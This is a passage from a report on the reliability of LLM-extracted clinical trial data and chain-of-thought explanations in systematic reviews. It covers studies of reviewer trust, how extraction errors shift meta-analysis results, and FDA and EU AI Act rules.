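|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.11 | 0.12 |

Laypeople put more trust in GPT-5's answers when doctors considered them logical, but not when doctors considered them accurate. For Gemini, trust rose with both ratings. The correlation between trust and accuracy was 0.03 for GPT-5, which suggests little or no connection, and 0.47 for Gemini. That is about as strong as one could expect, because the raters in each group agreed only moderately with one another, and ratings this noisy would rarely correlate above about 0.5 even if trust and accuracy were perfectly linked. With only 30 questions per model, these differences could be partly due to chance.

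These were short answers to patients, not reasoning about trial data, and reviewers know more than laypeople. But reviewers don't know everything about every field they cover, and expertise seems to matter a lot for spotting bad reasoning that sounds good.

In *Reliability of Large Language Model Generated Clinical Reasoning in Assisted Reproductive Technology*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) had DeepSeek-R1 explain decisions that doctors had already made for 200 fertility patients, much as Llama explained known numbers from Cochrane reviews. One couple needed genetic testing of their embryos, which requires injecting a sperm directly into each egg to avoid contaminating the DNA sample. In two of the three explanations for this couple, the reasoning was instead that ordinary IVF would be enough because the man's sperm was normal, which sounds reasonable to anyone who doesn't know about the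 contamination problem.

Senior fertility doctors rated the explanations without knowing which prompt had produced them. Under all three prompts, they gave higher scores for logic and clarity than for clinical accuracy. With the simplest prompt, the averages were 4.18 and 3.85 out of 5. The doctors also preferred the explanations from a prompt with carefully chosen examples. GPT-4o rated the same explanations, but it gave nearly all of them a 4, and its scores didn't differ meaningfully between prompts. So using an older general model to screen explanations for a reviewer might not help much.

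The doctors in Liu's study judged the reasoning itself, though. The treatment decisions came from human experts, so the study doesn't show whether an explanation helps a doctor notice a wrong answer.

### Wrong advice with and without an explanation

A study of medical diagnosis tested that more directly. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, asked 457 US clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases. The clinicians were randomly assigned to see AI models' predictions with or without explanations, and some of the models were deliberately biased.

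Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. Biased AI predictions lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points when shown alone and by 9.1 points when shown with explanations. The explanations didn't undo most of the harm. They may have helped slightly, but a difference of about two points could easily be due to chance.

The explanations were heat maps marking the parts of a chest X-ray that had influenced the model. Written reasoning might work better, since a clinician can disagree with a sentence more easily than with a coloured patch, but it might also be more persuasive when it is wrong. Unlike these clinicians, reviewers of trial data can often find the right number printed in the paper, so an explanation that leads them to it could help more than a heat map does.

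### Testing the reasoning on its own

To find out whether visible reasoning helps, researchers could give reviewers the same extracted values, some of them wrong, and randomly vary what appears beside each value. The belimumab trial, in which a model gave 17 serious adverse events although the paper's percentage implied 18, would look like this:

| Version | What the reviewer sees beside "17 of 111" |
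|---|---|
| No support | Nothing |
| Source quote | The table entry giving 16.2%, with its row and column headings |
| Chain of thought | The model's steps, ending with the table number and the two percentages |

Everyone would also have the full paper. Each reviewer would see all three versions, but for different trials, so that a careful reviewer wouldn't make one version look better than the others. The errors should be ones a model really made, with the reasoning it wrote at the time, because a model's justification of an invented error might be more or less convincing than its usual reasoning.

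The main result would be the percentage of wrong values that reviewers corrected. The researchers would also need to count the correct values that reviewers made wrong, since a reviewer who changes every value will also change all the wrong ones. They should record how long each review took and whether the reviewer opened the paper. A chain of thought could help reviewers find the right table, or it could do harm by making them think they don't need to look at it.

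The sample would have to be much larger than AutoForest's. Suppose reviewers correct 40% of wrong values with no support and 55% with a chain of thought. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, the study would need about 170 wrong values in each version if every decision were independent. If 17% of the values were wrong, as they were for AutoForest, each version would need about 1,000 values in total. Decisions by the same reviewer are related, so the real number would be higher.

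The proportion of errors should vary too. In *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR*, AI-assisted extraction of health economics data got an average of 13% of items wrong, including about a quarter of the cost figures. Better models will make fewer errors, and people may check less carefully after seeing fifty correct values in a row. An explanation that helps when one value in six is wrong might go unread when only one in a hundred is.

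The researchers should report the results separately for different kinds of error, since a quote may help most with invented numbers, while a chain of thought may help most with calculated ones. For missing data, they should compare a blank field with a note of where the model looked. If reviewers correct fewer errors when they can see the chain of thought, it would be safer to hide it until they have checked the paper.

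## When does an extraction error matter to a clinical decision, and who must check for it?

An extraction error matters when it changes the evidence enough that a doctor or guideline panel might decide differently. The test Pronesti and colleagues use, whether an error reverses a trial's conclusion, is a poor guide to this. In the stem cell review, misreading one patient in one trial cuts the pooled risk ratio from 1.88 to 1.43 without reversing that trial's conclusion. Misreading two patients in another trial hardly changes the pooled result, even though it does reverse the trial's conclusion.

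The people who write the review are mainly responsible for catching such errors. American and European device rules cover software that advises on individual patients, and a chain of thought wouldn't satisfy those rules on its own.

### Right conclusions from wrong numbers

On CochraneForest, the RL model built by Pronesti and colleagues reached the right conclusion for 81.6% of results but got every number right for only 42.2%. So at least 39.4% of results had a right conclusion but at least one wrong number, which is nearly half of the model's right conclusions.

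The gap is so large because one score treats a result as inexact if it is off by even one patient, while the other checks only which of three conclusions the result supports. A wide range of results counts as "inconclusive". In Panes 2016, the largest of the three stem cell trials, 57 of the 107 patients in the treatment arm reached remission. If a model extracted the other three numbers correctly, it could report any remission count from 30 to 58 and the trial would still be inconclusive.

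To measure how often errors do change the conclusion, Pronesti and colleagues use an error impact rate:

error impact rate = extraction errors that flip the conclusion ÷ all extraction errors

About a quarter of the RL model's errors flipped a conclusion (0.24 on CochraneForest and 0.28 on Yun's trials). For the untrained Qwen2.5-7B, the rates were 0.39 and 0.50. Training made the model's errors less common and, by this measure, less harmful.

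These rates don't quite fit the other scores, though. Pronesti and colleagues say they count errors "at the study level". If so, 24% of the results with a wrong number should also have a wrong conclusion. Since 57.8% of results had a wrong number, 13.9% of all conclusions should be wrong, but 18.4% were. The formula may have produced some wrong conclusions from correct numbers, but that can't explain the mismatch for the untrained model. The same calculation predicts that 33.2% of its conclusions were wrong, and only 30.3% were.

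The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy, so the rates are best treated as rough. But based on the other scores, at most 32% of the RL model's inexact results could have a wrong conclusion, and that figure assumes every wrong conclusion came from a wrong number.

A low error impact rate isn't always good either, because a model could lower its rate by making many more trivial errors without getting any more conclusions right.

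### Two patients in the Panes trial

In the control arm of Panes 2016, 43 of 105 patients reached remission. The risk ratio is 1.30, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.97 to 1.74, so the trial is inconclusive. If a model misread the 57 remissions in the stem cell arm as 58, the lower limit would rise to 0.99, and the trial would still be inconclusive. If it misread them as 59, the calculation would be:

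risk ratio = (59/107) ÷ (43/105) = 1.35

standard error = √(1/59 − 1/107 + 1/43 − 1/105) = 0.146

95% confidence interval = exp(0.297 ± 0.286) = 1.01 to 1.79

The whole interval is now above 1, so the code would classify the trial as supporting stem cells.

Clinically, very little has changed. The remission rate with stem cells has gone from 53% to 55%, compared with 41% in the control arm. A panel that wouldn't recommend the treatment for 12 extra remissions per 100 patients probably wouldn't recommend it for 14.

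A much worse error might not count as a flip. If the model wrote 30 instead of 57, the risk ratio would fall to 0.68, and stem cells would seem to make remission less likely. But the upper limit of the interval would be 1.002, so the trial would stay inconclusive.

In a small trial, a difference of one patient can change the conclusion. If the number of remissions among Hawkey's transplant patients were 9 instead of 8, the risk ratio would be 4.30 (1.04 to 17.74), and the trial would count as evidence for the transplant.

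### How an error moves the pooled estimate

Guideline panels mostly look at the pooled result, and an error can distort that without flipping any trial's conclusion. The stem cell review pooled its trials with a random-effects model, which allows the true effect to differ from trial to trial. Each trial's weight is

weight = 1 / (standard error² + τ²)

where τ² is the estimated variance of the true effects between trials. If the trials disagree a lot, τ² is large and the weights become more equal. If the trials agree, τ² is small and the most precise trial dominates.

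Rerunning the review's calculation with one misread number at a time gives these results:

| Misread number | Risk ratio for that trial | That trial's conclusion | Pooled risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 1.88 (0.80 to 4.41) |
| Panes: 59 remissions with stem cells instead of 57 | 1.35 (1.01 to 1.79) | Flips to supporting stem cells | 1.87 (0.84 to 4.17) |
| Hawkey: 3 control remissions instead of 2 | 2.55 (0.78 to 8.39) | Still inconclusive | 1.43 (0.97 to 2.10) |

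The Hawkey error does more damage because it brings that trial's estimate closer to the one from Panes. The trials then seem to agree, and the between-trial variance (τ²) falls from 0.26 to 0.02. This raises the weight of Panes from 68% to 88% and pulls the pooled estimate towards 1.30. The interval also narrows, and its upper limit falls by more than half. Miscounting one patient who wasn't in remission would therefore make a panel see a smaller benefit and have more confidence in it.

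The pooled result is inconclusive with or without this error, so even checking the pooled conclusion would not reveal it. A reviewer has to compare the estimate and its interval.

Pronesti and colleagues report the mean squared error of the effect estimates, which was 0.40 for the RL model on CochraneForest and 1.40 for the untrained one. This is closer to what a meta-analysis needs, but it averages errors in risk ratios with errors in mean differences measured in various units, and a few huge errors could account for most of it. A better test would be to rebuild forest plots from the model's numbers and compare the pooled results with the published ones. CochraneForest draws on 220 plots, enough for such a test, but the paper doesn't report one.

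### Judgements that the formula leaves out

Even with perfect numbers, the fixed formula can't do everything a reviewer does, such as judge whether an outcome is good or bad for patients. If the 59 and 43 events in the altered Panes trial were deaths instead of remissions, the formula as printed would classify the trial as supporting the treatment with more deaths.

Reviewers deal with this by labelling the two sides of the forest plot. In the stem cell plot, the right-hand side is marked "Favors Stem Cell". If the outcome were deaths, the reviewers would swap the labels. A program could do the same if somebody told it which direction was good. Deciding that usually takes no expertise, but the answer sometimes depends on the patients. Weight gain, for example, is a benefit in a trial for anorexia and a harm in most trials of antipsychotic drugs.

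Arms with no events need a judgement too. For Melmed 2015 (4 of 28 against 0 of 16), adding the usual half a patient to the events and non-events in each arm gives:

risk ratio = (4.5/29) ÷ (0.5/17) = 5.28

But the risk ratio of 5.28 depends heavily on the size of the correction. Adding a tenth of a patient instead of a half would give 23.6. An experienced reviewer would put little trust in either figure, and Melmed's weight of 7.9% limits its effect on the pooled result. Someone who sees only "5.28" in a model's output might take it for a fivefold benefit.

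Missing data are harder to fix with a better formula. A reviewer who can't find a number can leave the trial out of the pooled estimate and ask why the number is missing, since investigators sometimes don't report disappointing results. The model doesn't flag missing numbers, so if it fills the gap with a guess, nobody will ask why the number is missing. The guess will look like any other number in the forest plot and be weighted the same way.

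In their test on 58 trials, Li and colleagues prompted the models to give a confidence level and a source section for every item. They also propose sorting items into those to automate, those for a person to review, and those that still need human judgement, based partly on how much error each item can tolerate. The stem cell plot suggests that this tolerance is hard to know in advance, because the effect of an error in one trial's data also depends on what the other trials found.

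### What evidence organisations expect of review teams

Systematic review authors must make sure that the numbers are right, whatever software they used. Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence, which support such reviews, agreed on this in November 2025. Their joint *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis* makes review authors "ultimately responsible" for their work, including the decision to use AI.

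The four organisations also support the aims of a longer set of recommendations called Responsible use of AI in Evidence Synthesis (RAISE). These cover many kinds of automation, so they would apply to a team using AutoForest, Elicit or a general chatbot. RAISE has separate advice for review authors, methodologists, AI developers and the organisations that commission or publish reviews. It is a professional standard, not a law, but a publisher can presumably reject a review that ignores it.

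Cochrane expects review authors to report their use of AI transparently and to ensure that it doesn't compromise the rigour of the review. Saving the model's chain of thought with each number can help with transparency, because readers can then see which table the model cited.

A chain of thought isn't evidence that the tool works. In Cochrane's version of the statement, Flemyng and co-authors (2025) worry that commercial AI tools are often opaque about their limitations and lack appropriate validation. According to *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR*, RAISE stresses validating outputs and monitoring continuously as well as documenting methods. To validate an extraction tool, a team could have two people independently extract data from a sample of the trials, then compare the model's numbers and the resulting pooled estimates with theirs. The team would have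 to repeat this after a major model update.

It is less clear how much validation is enough. Members of the RAISE team listed what counts as "acceptable validation" among the discussion questions in their slides for the US National Academies. A team that used the error impact rate to set a threshold would miss errors like the one in Hawkey's control arm.

### American rules on decision-support software

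In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its makers intend it for diagnosing or treating patients. In 2016, Congress exempted some software that advises health professionals. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January, is the agency's current guidance on this exemption. The guidance isn't binding, but the law behind it is. To qualify, software has to meet four criteria:

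1. It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as heart traces.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or peer-reviewed studies.
3. It supports a health professional's decision without replacing their judgement.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

A tool that only fills in a forest plot for a review team makes no recommendation about a patient, so it probably isn't a medical device. If a published review included the wrong count for Hawkey's control arm, doctors across the country could rely on that count even though the FDA had never examined the software.

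The criteria would matter if somebody built the extraction model into a tool for doctors. Pronesti and colleagues mention "clinical decision support pipelines" as a future use. In one of two similar FDA examples, software ranks cancer drugs for a patient by analysing outcomes in a database of clinical studies. The software meets the fourth criterion because the doctor can see how the developers selected the studies, identify the full reports, and read a summary of each study's strength. The doctor can also see why one drug ranks above another and which studies best match the patient.

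The other example is a similar tool for depression. The user can't get the full study reports, and the software doesn't identify the studies that best match the patient. The FDA concludes that a doctor couldn't review the basis for the recommendations, so the tool is a device. This brings it under FDA oversight but doesn't ban it.

A chain of thought wouldn't meet the fourth criterion by itself. It might explain where the 57 in the Panes row came from, but the doctor also needs to know why the software included that trial and how similar its patients are to the doctor's own patient. The FDA also recommends describing how the developers validated the software and with what results.

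When the full reports are available, a traceable chain of thought could be quite useful, because a doctor who reads "Table 3, 16.2%" can open the belimumab paper and find the table. Although the FDA doesn't ask for a chain of thought or mention faithfulness, it wants doctors to understand how the software applied its logic to the patient, and an unfaithful explanation could mislead them about that.

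Missing data would also be a problem. The FDA recommends that the software flag missing, corrupted or unexpected input values for the doctor. This recommendation mainly concerns patient data, but the agency also wants recommendations to rest on inputs that "do not omit material information". A model that guesses a number when a trial paper reports none would make that hard to guarantee.

Unchecked extraction might even fail the second criterion. Besides patient data, the FDA accepts peer-reviewed studies, clinical guidelines, and other information that someone has "independently verified and validated as accurate". A database of unchecked numbers that a model extracted from peer-reviewed papers isn't itself peer-reviewed. The guidance doesn't address this case directly.

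The fourth criterion covers whether doctors can review the basis for a recommendation, not whether they actually do. The FDA recognises the risk of automation bias and doesn't accept software for urgent decisions under this criterion, because doctors are unlikely to have time for a review. It also says that some developers may need to run usability tests. Developers could use these tests to measure how many real extraction errors doctors find.

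### European rules and their new dates

The EU's AI Act has its most detailed safety duties for "high-risk" systems, and for medical software these don't apply yet. They were due to start in 2026 and 2027, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them:

| Kind of high-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone uses listed in the Act | 2 December 2027 |
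| AI in regulated products, including medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

*Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, lists the stand-alone uses as being in fields such as biometrics, employment and education. Reading trial papers for a review doesn't seem to be one of them.

The date for regulated products matters only if the software is a medical device and device law requires an outside assessment of it. OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2019-11*, a summary of European guidance on medical software, classifies software as a medical device if it processes data for the benefit of individual patients, but not if it only aggregates data for population-level research. An extraction tool for systematic reviews looks much more like research software, while one that recommends a treatment for a particular patient would probably be a device. The maker's stated purpose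 determines the classification, so the same model could be a device in one product and not in another.

A system already on the EU market when the duties start in August 2028 has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The European Commission can also limit duties under the AI Act where medical device law already gives equivalent protection.

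Companies that provide AI systems and organisations that use them already have a milder duty to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, whether or not the systems are high-risk. Before the July changes, they had to *ensure* a sufficient level of literacy. For a team that extracts trial data, useful training might include examples of sensible explanations with wrong numbers.

Of the duties for high-risk systems, human oversight bears most directly on written reasoning. Article 14, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires providers to supply the system in a way that lets the people overseeing it understand its capacities and limitations, watch for anomalies, and stay aware of automation bias.

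A chain of thought could help an overseer spot an anomaly, as when the fine-tuned model wrote about deaths in answer to a question about serious adverse events. But it can't show the model's limitations. An overseer of the RL model would need to know, from tests on many papers, that nearly a third of the numbers it gave with sensible reasoning were wrong and that it doesn't flag missing data. If fluent reasoning makes people check less, showing them the reasoning could work against the requirement on automation bias.

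*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, criticises the Act for putting this requirement mainly on providers. It argues that the Act doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias, and that awareness is difficult to enforce. Context seems especially important for extraction because, even if a provider links every number to its source, the hospital or review team decides whether anyone has time to open the link.
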